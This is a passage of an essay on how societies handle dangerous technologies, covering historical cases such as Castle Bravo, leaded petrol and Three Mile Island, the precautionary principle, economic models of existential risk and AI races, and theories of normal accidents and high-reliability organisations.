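Experts can also miss a danger even when they try hard to calculate it. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they thought only one, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but the other, lithium-7, also turned into tritium, which fuels fusion. Nielsen writes that the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and that the number of deaths is still in dispute.

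More ordinary caution might not have helped at Castle Bravo, because the designers weren't worried about lithium-7 and so had no reason to delay the test until they had studied it. Nielsen groups asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs with Castle Bravo as dangers in nature that people understood too late. That is true of CFCs but not really of leaded petrol, since Henderson understood the danger well enough to refuse General Motors' money to study it.

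Physicists got a more important calculation right in 1946, when they concluded that a hydrogen bomb couldn't ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life. But the miscalculation at Castle Bravo is a reason not to trust such results completely. If a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, and one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, then most of the remaining risk comes from the possible mistake.

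Experiments can also give false reassurance. Anders Sandberg, who studies global catastrophes, discusses an example in *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*, which he named after a 1940 article in Scientific American. French physicists had started a nuclear chain reaction in uranium and found that it died out, because the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms. The article reported that most scientists thought such reactions would probably always die out. Within five years, engineers had built reactors by slowing the neutrons down, and had built a bomb with plutonium, which fast neutrons split readily. Sandberg argues that a negative result is reassuring only if nobody can change the conditions that produced it.

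### The case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that even when experts can't foresee harms, people should generally go ahead rather than move slowly, because they discover most dangers, and most ways of reducing them, by trying things and correcting what goes wrong. In his view, a rule that allows only what someone has already proved safe demands "trial without error". Thierer, a policy researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, quotes Wildavsky's objection that if you must know the outcome before you act, you can't do anything.

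Wildavsky also argued that forbidding trials is itself dangerous, because making new things harder to try leaves more existing hazards in place. A regulator in 1930 who had demanded proof that CFCs were harmless would have kept ammonia refrigerants in people's kitchens. In *Risk and Culture*, he and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that suppressing one risk often shifts it to people who may be less used to dealing with it.

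Thierer says *Searching for Safety* inspired his own book, *Permissionless Innovation*, which argues that governments should let people experiment with new technologies by default, unless somebody makes a strong case that serious harm will follow. He thinks courts, competitors and regulators can deal with other problems as they come up. This default concerns permission rather than safety. The technology doesn't have to be safe at first, but people do have to notice the harm and correct it while the losses are still bearable.

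The Comet airliner met that condition, but leaded petrol didn't. The United States in effect ran a trial of leaded petrol on its whole population for 50 years, and for most of that time no one independent recorded the results. Wildavsky makes a strong case that trials are needed, but a weaker one about who will look for the errors, particularly when the people who profit from a trial aren't the ones it hurts.

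Collingridge, usually remembered for the dilemma, also believed in trial and error. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes would be quick and cheap to correct. That favours small units, short construction times, and keeping several options open. A country with fifty small power stations can abandon a bad design more easily than one with two enormous ones. But large plants often produce power more cheaply, and a country that builds small ones gives up that saving whether or not anything goes wrong.

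He also noticed that some errors are hard to detect because acting on them makes them look correct. Energy planners who fear shortages may assume that demand will grow fast and build extra power stations. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, and the forecast looks correct. Nobody finds out whether saving energy would have been better, so trial and error can't correct the mistake.

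### Precaution and false alarms

Under the *precautionary principle*, the possibility of discovering a harm too late is a reason to act early. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty isn't a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Some supporters go further and want the maker of a new product to prove that it is safe. Henderson took this position in the 1920s, when he said that nobody should put tetraethyl lead into general use without "absolute proof" that it posed no danger to the public.

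He was right about lead, but no product could pass that test. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because those carry risks too. The Rio version avoids this objection but doesn't specify how much evidence of a threat is enough or how much the measures may cost. A growing number of European laws now include the principle. In *More or less precaution?*, the European Environment Agency blames opposition to it on businesses that fear short-term costs and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence of harm.

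A more serious reason for opposition is the fear of false alarms. All 14 histories in the agency's 2001 volume described missed warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They collected 88 supposed false alarms, mostly from books by critics of regulation, and checked each against the scientific literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk didn't exist.

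Hansen and Tickner found that only four of the 88 cases they examined were false alarms. One was the 1976 swine flu scare, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some people died as a result of the campaign. The others were saccharin, food irradiation, and a blight of American maize. In about a third of the cases the risk turned out to be real, and in another third scientists hadn't settled the question. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

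That conclusion is stronger than their count allows. Four false alarms out of 88 is under 5 percent, but the unsettled cases can't fairly count as correct alarms. Among the cases they classed as either real or false, roughly 4 in 33, or 12 percent, were false. Their standard for calling an alarm false is also hard to meet, because proving that something is harmless takes a great deal of evidence. For example, they classed brain cancer from mobile phones as unsettled, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link.

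The definition leaves out other mistakes too. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism doesn't count, because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although frightened parents refused it and measles came back. A rule against a real but tiny risk doesn't count either, even if it costs far more than it saves or blocks something useful, as some delays to new drugs have.

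The 2001 histories also cover only what the European Environment Agency itself calls "a selection" of hazards. Researchers who start with a known disaster and search the archives will usually find somebody who warned about it, because somebody warns about almost everything. Suppose scientists had issued 1,000 equally credible warnings in the twentieth century. The same 14 histories could have been written whether 900 of those warnings were right or only 50. To know how seriously to take a new warning, we would need a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. The 88 cases don't provide one, since critics of regulation picked most of them because they looked false.

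The histories are still good evidence that institutions can ignore a well-founded warning for decades, which refutes a strong version of the institutional reading. But they can't show that acting on most warnings would do more good than harm.

### When is it worth waiting?

How long to wait depends on what waiting would teach and on whether people can undo a mistake. Suppose that using a new technology now brings an immediate gain of 10. It brings a further 100 later if it is harmless, which has a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it does irreversible harm costing 1,500. The expected value of using it now is

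10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −50

Now suppose that a test would reveal the truth. People who wait for it lose the immediate gain of 10, but they use the technology only if it is harmless:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

Waiting is therefore better by 140. But if people could undo the harm for 20, using the technology at once would be worth

10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 98

That is 8 more than waiting. The probability of harm is the same in both calculations, so two people who agree on how likely the harm is can still disagree about precaution if only one of them thinks the harm is reversible. Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice *option value*.

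If the harm is irreversible, using the technology now is better than waiting for the test only if the probability of harm is below 1 in 150, or about 0.7 percent. Using it now is better than giving it up altogether if the probability is below about 7 percent. Between those figures, two people can calculate correctly and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one is comparing use with a permanent ban and the other is comparing it with waiting for a test.

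A larger immediate gain would also change the answer. If using the technology now brought more than 150 instead of 10, perhaps by saving people who are dying today, waiting would be a mistake even though the harm is irreversible. In practice, a test may miss the harm, as tests did with the Pentium chip and the Comet. If it catches only half of the harmful technologies, the value of waiting falls from 90 to 15.

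The case for waiting fails if only use can reveal the harm. People who wait then learn nothing, give up the 10, and face the same gamble as before, now worth −60. Their best choice is never to use the technology, which is worth 0 but gives up a 90 percent chance of gaining 110. CFCs were in roughly this position in 1930. People would have learned nothing about the ozone layer from a ten-year delay unless someone had happened to study it.

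Wildavsky's supporters have a good answer to this, which is to use the technology on a small scale first. Suppose people release a hundredth of the planned amount, that this brings a hundredth of the immediate gain and risks a hundredth of the harm, and that it reveals the truth. The expected value is

0.1 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 15 = 88.6

Releasing a technology on a small scale first is almost as good as a perfect test, but only if the harm shows up at that scale and stays confined to it. A small release of CFCs would have done no measurable damage, so it would not have revealed the danger. An organism that multiplies might spread beyond a small release.

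### Asilomar

Biologists faced the second of these problems in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread among people. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists worldwide to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to continue.

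The scientists at Asilomar combined precaution with trial and error, starting with precaution. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. One safeguard was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which made an experiment that might have been irreversible closer to a small trial. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding, then relaxed them over the following years as experience accumulated.

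The feared disaster never happened, but that is weak evidence that the safeguards prevented it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says the episode can be read as either responsible management or a dangerous step that happened to turn out well. If the probability of disaster without safeguards had been 10 percent, nothing would have happened nine times out of ten anyway. Other critics use the same uneventful outcome to argue that the pause was unnecessary. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed Berg's letter but soon regretted it. But a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist, and this one delayed only part of one field by a year or two.

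Asilomar is hard to copy because the researchers were few and knew one another, most of them depended on public money, and hardly anyone was yet selling a product. Leaded petrol, by contrast, already had the backing of General Motors and Standard Oil when the warnings came. Asilomar's participants were also mostly deciding on behalf of everyone else. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and temporarily halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT. Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify them in advance.

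### Protective technologies first

Asilomar delayed some research until safeguards were ready. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed applying this idea to technology in general, under the name *differential technological development*. He argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For biology, he suggested promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the development of biological weapons as long as possible. He thought bans on profitable technologies would usually fail, so it was more realistic to change the order in which technologies arrive.

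Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. But his main objection is that people often can't tell which technologies are protective. A country that feels safe behind a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to strike first. Vaccines could help an attacker who had immunised his own side. Deliberately altering the climate might limit global warming, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon.

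Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would include it now, though he finds it plausible that we will need it for defence. He suggests fashion may explain part of the change, since more people publicly worried about nanotechnology than about AI in 2002.

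Putting technologies in the right order requires the early knowledge that Collingridge said people lack. Nielsen's clear examples of protective technology include flame-retardant building materials, and asbestos was one such material. CFCs protected families from poisonous refrigerants. A government following Bostrom's advice in 1930 would have had good reason to speed up both.

This objection is weaker when people already understand both the danger and the protection, as they do with vaccines against viruses now in circulation. It is also weaker when people keep checking whether a technology still reduces risk. Nielsen recommends that independent groups do this regularly. Britain wrote its first asbestos rules in 1931, after 33 years of warnings that such a group could have reviewed.

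## Do societies choose more safety as they grow richer?

Rich societies can afford to test a product for longer, or to give it up, more easily than poor ones can. Some economists argue that growth makes societies safer because people who already have plenty gain little from having more but still have their lives to lose. If they are right, there is an economic explanation for Pinker's observation that people came to value life more over the twentieth century. Safety still wouldn't be automatic, since people have to buy it or vote for it, but there would be a reason to expect that they will.

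### What a year of life is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a theory of growth around this idea. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, argues that the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so that a society eventually prefers safety to further consumption growth. He measures how good a year of life is with a standard formula:

u(c) = b + c^(1−g) ÷ (1−g)

Here c is the person's consumption, g measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and b is a constant that makes living better than being dead, which counts as zero. Dividing u(c) by the benefit of one more unit of consumption, u′(c), gives the value of the year in units of consumption. If g is 2, then u(c) is b − 1/c and u′(c) is 1/c², so a year of life is worth

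u(c) ÷ u′(c) = c × (bc − 1)

Suppose a year of life is worth 5 times annual consumption today. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate of about that size for the United States in 2019. Then bc − 1 is 5, so bc is 6. If consumption doubles, bc becomes 12, and a year of life is worth 11 times the new consumption, or 22 times the old. Doubling a person's consumption therefore more than quadruples the amount they would give up for a year of life.

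The table starts from 5 in every row and shows how much depends on g. (When g is exactly 1, the formula becomes b + log c.)

| g | Value of a year after consumption doubles, as a multiple of new consumption | As a multiple of old consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 1.5 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 22 |

In every row, people pay more for safety as they get richer, but if g is below 1, they pay a smaller share of what they have. If g is above 1, a year of life can't be worth more than b, however much a person consumes, so a rich person would gain little by consuming more but lose a great deal by dying. In a plain-language article also called *Life and Growth*, Jones asks whether people who are already well off would rather have another flat-screen TV or more days in which to enjoy what they have.

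### Russian roulette

Jones (2013), in a draft of *Life and Growth*, begins with a simple model that he compares to Russian roulette. Each generation can do research, which will probably raise its consumption but has a small chance of killing it. Research is worth the risk if

growth in consumption > (chance of disaster ÷ chance of success) × value of life as a multiple of consumption

If research would raise consumption by 2 percent and the multiple is 5, people will accept a chance of disaster of up to about 1 in 250. Once they are twice as rich and the multiple has risen to 11, they will accept only about 1 in 550. If g is 1 or more, some later generation will be so rich that it stops research, even though research is no more dangerous than before. If g is below 1, research can go on forever.

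Research also saves lives, so Jones adds a second model in which scientists can work either on consumption or on safety. In this model consumption never stops growing, but it might grow by 1 percent a year instead of 4. As people get richer, each life becomes more valuable, but there are fewer deaths left to prevent. Scientists move into safety only if the first effect is stronger, which requires g to be greater than 1 + e. Here e is the percentage by which deaths fall when safety spending rises by 1 percent.

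For a rough estimate of e, Jones notes that American death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year between 1960 and 2007, while health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 0.3, so g has to be above roughly 1.3. That threshold is probably a little too high, because health spending wasn't the only thing that reduced deaths.

Most of the research Jones cites puts g above this threshold. Economists who study share prices and people's choices about work commonly use values above 1.5. But g also describes how willing people are to move spending from one year to another, and the evidence on that is mixed. Two studies suggest that g could be below 1. All these economists inferred g from choices about money, while the theory assumes that the same value describes choices about death.

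### How the value of a life rises with income

A more direct approach is to look at how much money people demand for taking risks. In the earlier wage example, 10,000 workers together wanted an extra 5 million dollars a year for a danger that would kill one of them on average. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*, but the term doesn't mean that any of the workers would agree to die for 5 million dollars.

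Jones found surprisingly little evidence on how the value of a life changes with income, and the studies he cites reach different results. Viscusi and Aldy (2003) pooled many earlier estimates and found that the value rises less than in proportion to income. Costa and Kahn (2004) and Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2000) tracked it over time and found that it rises about twice as fast as income, which would fit a g of around 2. If income doubles, a value of 5 million dollars grows to about 7 million if it rises half as fast as income in percentage terms, and to 20 million if it rises twice as fast.

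The studies that follow people over time may exaggerate the effect of income, because other things change too. For example, workers may learn more about the dangers of their jobs. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Crawford suggests that life became more precious because the world became safer. When cholera or a mine collapse could kill you any day, he says, one more risk didn't matter as much. By this reasoning, someone with 40 years ahead of her loses twice as much by dying as someone with 20, even if they earn the same. People would then demand more safety as the world became safer, even if their incomes didn't grow.

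Countries' spending is consistent with Jones's theory. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. Health spending also grew as a share of the economy between 1971 and 2010 in all 16 rich countries with figures for both years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the sharp rise in alternative energy research as another possible shift towards safety.

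However, medicine is the easiest kind of safety to sell, because someone who pays for a heart drug gets the benefit herself. She would get almost none of the benefit from paying to make a distant laboratory safer. Income isn't all that matters even for familiar dangers, since Americans are richer than the Japanese but more likely to die on the roads.

### A risk that rises and then falls

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, apply the same idea to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In the 2024 version of their paper, the yearly risk is

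risk = d × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which is also the most people could consume. They consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The constant d sets the overall level of risk. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. But because β is greater than α, people can always reduce the risk by putting all the gains from new technology into safety.

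In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level, x falls to ½ and the risk halves, because 2 × (½)² = ½. They could also raise consumption by about 41 percent and leave the risk unchanged.

Whether people make the sacrifice depends on how rich they are. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent a year and people have 40 years left, each worth 5 times annual consumption, so that a life is worth 200 years' consumption. Giving up 1 percent of consumption for a year cuts that year's risk by about 2 percent of its size, from 0.1 to 0.098 percent. The benefit, as a share of a year's consumption, is

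0.00002 × 200 = 0.4 percent

That is less than the sacrifice costs, so people don't make it. When technology and consumption have doubled, the risk is 0.2 percent and, with g equal to 2, each year of life is worth 11 times consumption. The same sacrifice now brings

0.00004 × 440 ≈ 1.8 percent

People therefore accept a growing risk while they are poor and start paying for safety once they are rich enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk *Kuznets curve*, after the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as a country develops.

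The risk also has to fall fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year makes catastrophe certain eventually. If the risk starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 0.4 percent of its size each year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is only about 22 percent. In the model, the risk falls fast enough only if g is above 1. With g at 1.5 and technology growing by 2 percent a year, the risk eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year. Consumption then grows by only 0.8 percent a year, because people put so much of the gain into safety.

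In their simulation, which assumes a risk of about 0.1 percent a year today, humanity has a 65 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for good. They chose the inputs partly to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent figure is not a forecast.

### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people who worry about long-term survival should often want faster technological progress. If humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage in which the risk is 0.2 percent a year, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the total risk from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Faster growth also makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner, and the prospect of a better future gives them more reason to protect it now. But the effect can be small. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points.

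This works only if protective technology speeds up as well. If a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and the protection against it in 30, people are exposed for 10 years. If both arrive in half the time, the exposure lasts 5 years. If only the dangerous technology arrives sooner, in 10 years, the exposure lasts 20. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this and say that choosing which technologies to speed up may reduce risk more than speeding up everything, which is close to Bostrom's proposal.

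The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each of a hundred experiments has its own small chance of disaster, the total risk is the same whether people do them in ten years or fifty. If running many at once makes each more dangerous, doing them faster raises the total risk. In both cases, never doing them would be safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that spending on safety can make faster development less risky here too, but this result depends partly on their assumption that one safety measure covers many experiments at once. Testing waste water for new diseases does that, but protective equipment doesn't if every laboratory has to buy its own.

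The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is more careful about how fast growth should be. It says that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but beyond it they have to choose between faster growth and lower risk.

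Some readers draw a stronger conclusion from the paper. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But it also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate can be finite. A pause is also different from stopping forever. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, a five-year pause adds about half a percentage point to the total risk, so it improves safety if people use the time to reduce later risk by more than that.

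### How much risk is AI worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks when to continue rapid AI progress and when to stop, given that AI might raise growth or cause human extinction. According to the *Faster, please!* newsletter article *AI acceleration*, he finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction.

People who agree about how dangerous AI is could still disagree about whether to build it if they differ on how much good extra money does. The formula from *Life and Growth* shows how. If g is 2 and bc is 6, a year of life today is already five-sixths as good as a year with unlimited consumption, so a person would accept at most a 1 in 6 chance of death in exchange for unlimited consumption. After her consumption had doubled, she would accept at most 1 in 12. But if g were 1, there would be no upper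 limit to how good a year could be, and unlimited consumption would be worth almost any risk.

Jones makes an exception if AI could help people live longer. If someone with 40 years left accepted a 50 percent chance of dying immediately in exchange for a 50 percent chance of living 80 more years, their life expectancy would stay the same. In this formula, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. But the calculation leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, and extinction would also kill people who never agreed to the gamble.

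### If nobody acts for everyone

These models mostly assume a planner who chooses for all of society. In his 2013 draft, Jones deliberately leaves out harms that people impose on one another, but he notes that they could matter particularly for existential risks.

Suppose instead that ten identical countries each cause a tenth of the risk in the earlier example. When technology has doubled, all ten would gain if each gave up 1 percent of its consumption, because each would get a benefit worth 1.8 percent. A country that acted alone would cut the world's risk by only a tenth as much. It would do nothing, because it would give up 1 percent of its consumption for a benefit worth 0.18 percent.

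Growth eventually solves this problem, but only after a long delay. On these numbers, the ten countries would start paying for safety together when they were about 1.5 times as rich as today, but each would start paying alone only when it was about 4.6 times as rich. At 2 percent growth, the second point comes about 55 years after the first, and the yearly risk triples in between.

Competition can make the delay worse, because a country or company that slows down to be careful may lose the race. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026, draft) finds in a simple model that teams racing to build powerful AI may invest less in safety than a planner would. A team with a large lead can sometimes be as careful as the planner and still win. If racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually stop racing, though often later than would be best. These results are theoretical, not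 evidence about any actual race.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result depends on good policy, and that slowing down could be safer if policy failed badly enough for long enough. They say they aren't arguing against regulation, since growth reduces risk in their model largely by making regulation strict sooner. They cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who think governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary economic standards. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies these risks, estimated that the world spent about 100 million dollars on reducing them in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much higher, because his estimate leaves out what people give up through regulation.

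### Unknown dangers and limited time

People can't pay to avoid a danger they don't know about, however rich they are. Lead pollution from petrol in the United States rose to a peak as the country grew much richer between the 1920s and the 1970s, and then fell, in a pattern that resembles a Kuznets curve. But most Americans in the 1950s didn't know that lead was harming their children's intelligence, so they hadn't chosen to accept that harm in return for cheaper motoring. The rise and fall of a risk is therefore weak evidence that wealth reduced it.

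Safety spending also has to work. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model assumed consumption causes existential risk, when technology is the more plausible cause of the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model answers this objection because the risk now rises with technology itself. But they still assume that people can always buy enough safety by consuming less. If β were smaller than α, the risk would keep rising even if people put all the gains from new technology into safety.

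Nobody has measured how much safer a given amount of research makes AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows why this matters when a rival limits the time available. In Gan's scenario, safety researchers have to make the most advanced system about 57 times less dangerous to keep the risk below a fixed monthly limit, which means halving the danger almost six times. The company has 30 months before it falls too far behind its rival. If each halving takes about three months with all of the company's computing power, the work takes about 17 months and meets the deadline. If each halving takes six months, the company can't meet both the limit and the deadline.

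Gan also finds that doing safety research first and then developing AI at the usual pace could leave an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, while customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements. But they show how a delay can reduce risk if people use it for safety research, even though slowing everything equally might not.

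Growing richer takes time too. At 2 percent growth, consumption rises by only about 10 percent in five years. If g is 2, that raises the value of a year of life from 5 times consumption to about 5.6 times. This would hardly change how much people spend protecting themselves from a technology that became dangerous within those five years. AI could make people richer much faster, but it might also become dangerous faster.

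## Can organisations of fallible people run dangerous technologies safely?

A society that pays for safety still depends on people who get tired, misread dials and want to finish on time. The institutional reading is that good organisations make up for these weaknesses. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that organisations can't do this with some technologies, however hard they try, and that adding warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident.

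### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory is about two features of a system. One is *complex interaction*, where small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators can't immediately understand. The other is *tight coupling*, where there is so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

Perrow gives examples in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over from one who is ill. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, engineers can see why. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thinks that such a system will eventually have a serious accident even if everybody does their job well, and he calls this a *normal accident*. It may be very rare, but he considers it normal in the way that dying is normal, although each of us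 does it only once.

His main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. That water carried heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves in their pipes closed after maintenance, so no water got through. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but its fuel kept producing heat. Pressure in the reactor's own cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open.

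The operators thought the valve was shut because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. According to The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, they blamed the loss of water on a leak they already knew about. Steam then pushed up the water level on a gauge, which made the system look too full, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do. More than two hours passed before someone who had just arrived suspected the valve and closed another one in the same pipe. About half of the core melted, but the thick building around the reactor held and very little radiation escaped.

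Perrow counts four failures here, three of which had happened before. He thinks the operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. He concludes that people should abandon technologies like this if an accident could kill hundreds, or else scale them back or redesign them to be simpler and have more slack.

But someone could perhaps have foreseen this accident. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They did no damage because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned his colleagues, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that in a series of famous disasters, including Three Mile Island, people knew about the hazards beforehand and failed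 to act for social, political and economic reasons. If so, the accident was a failure to learn, which is easier to fix than a failure that learning couldn't have prevented.

Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because people decide only afterwards which accidents were "normal". In 1987 some of his critics listed Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, as accidents that met his criteria. Perrow later wrote that neither did, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes.

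### Organisations that rarely fail

Those critics, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that Perrow had looked too much at failures. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that did dangerous work every day and seldom had a disaster, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They chose air traffic control, a Californian power company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The psychologist Karl Weick later developed their ideas.

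*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes life on the carriers. Aircraft land on a short, moving deck among fuel and bombs, and many of the crew are about 20 years old. Almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. Rochlin and his colleagues think this turnover helps safety, because everyone is always teaching or learning and newcomers keep questioning the routine. The Navy is strictly hierarchical, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has a duty to halt flight operations if he sees a danger, and he isn't punished if he turns out to be wrong.

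The researchers also credit constant cross-checking. Before each landing, crews adjust the four engines that control the stopping cables to suit the plane's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the plane's hook, and if it is too light, the plane can roll off the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people listen in as crews read out the settings. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. Experienced sailors could recall perhaps six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years, and the researchers put the rate at about one in a million.

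That error rate is impressive, but it covers only one task, and planes can crash on landing for many other reasons. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities. They also object to how Roberts defined high reliability. She counted an organisation as highly reliable if it had avoided catastrophe on tens of thousands of occasions when one could have happened. If a disaster is possible in any of the 86,400 seconds in a day, an organisation that had one every day would still meet that definition.

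The researchers also chose their organisations for their good records. They would have needed to look for the same habits in organisations that failed to find out whether cross-checking or the freedom to halt operations prevents accidents. Perrow started from accidents, so he has the opposite problem, which he points out in other people's work. He says that investigators who find two faulty conditions after an accident blame both, but nobody checks the plants that had the same two conditions and no accident.

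### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories using declassified records of American nuclear weapons. No nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces Sagan's list of what each side expects, and the table gives part of it in simpler words.

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
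|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Safety can come first | Safety competes with other goals |
| Backups | Make the whole more reliable than its parts | Add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Training | Prepares people for emergencies | Can't cover what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Accidents and simulations teach people to do better | Blame and false reports prevent learning |

Sagan found a history of close calls that fitted the second column better. In the 1960s, for example, the Air Force kept a bomber with nuclear weapons flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there to prevent false alarms. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The ordinary explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.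 A nuclear explosion could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and so caused a false alarm by making the accident look like a Soviet attack.

Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another of Sagan's cases. When the Cuban missile crisis began in 1962, a missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was waiting for a test launch. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile on schedule. Everyone had followed the plan, but a Soviet observer who knew about the warheads might have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

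Organisations may also put other goals ahead of safety. In the 1970s, according to Borrie, government scientists wanted to add safety devices to existing warheads, but the Air Force preferred to spend the money on new weapons. This was despite a clear warning in 1961, when a bomber broke up over North Carolina and one of its bombs went through most of the steps towards exploding before a single low-voltage switch stopped it.

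High-reliability researchers could reply that the switch worked, and that decades without an accidental explosion are worth more than a list of frightening stories. The record does rule out a very high risk, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the chance of an accidental explosion had been 1 percent every year since 1945, the chance of having none by now would still be

0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44

La Porte also objected that his group had described how some organisations behave and had never promised that others could avoid accidents by copying them. That is a fair defence of the research, but it gives little support to anyone who wants to rely on the findings.

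### Why extra barriers disappoint

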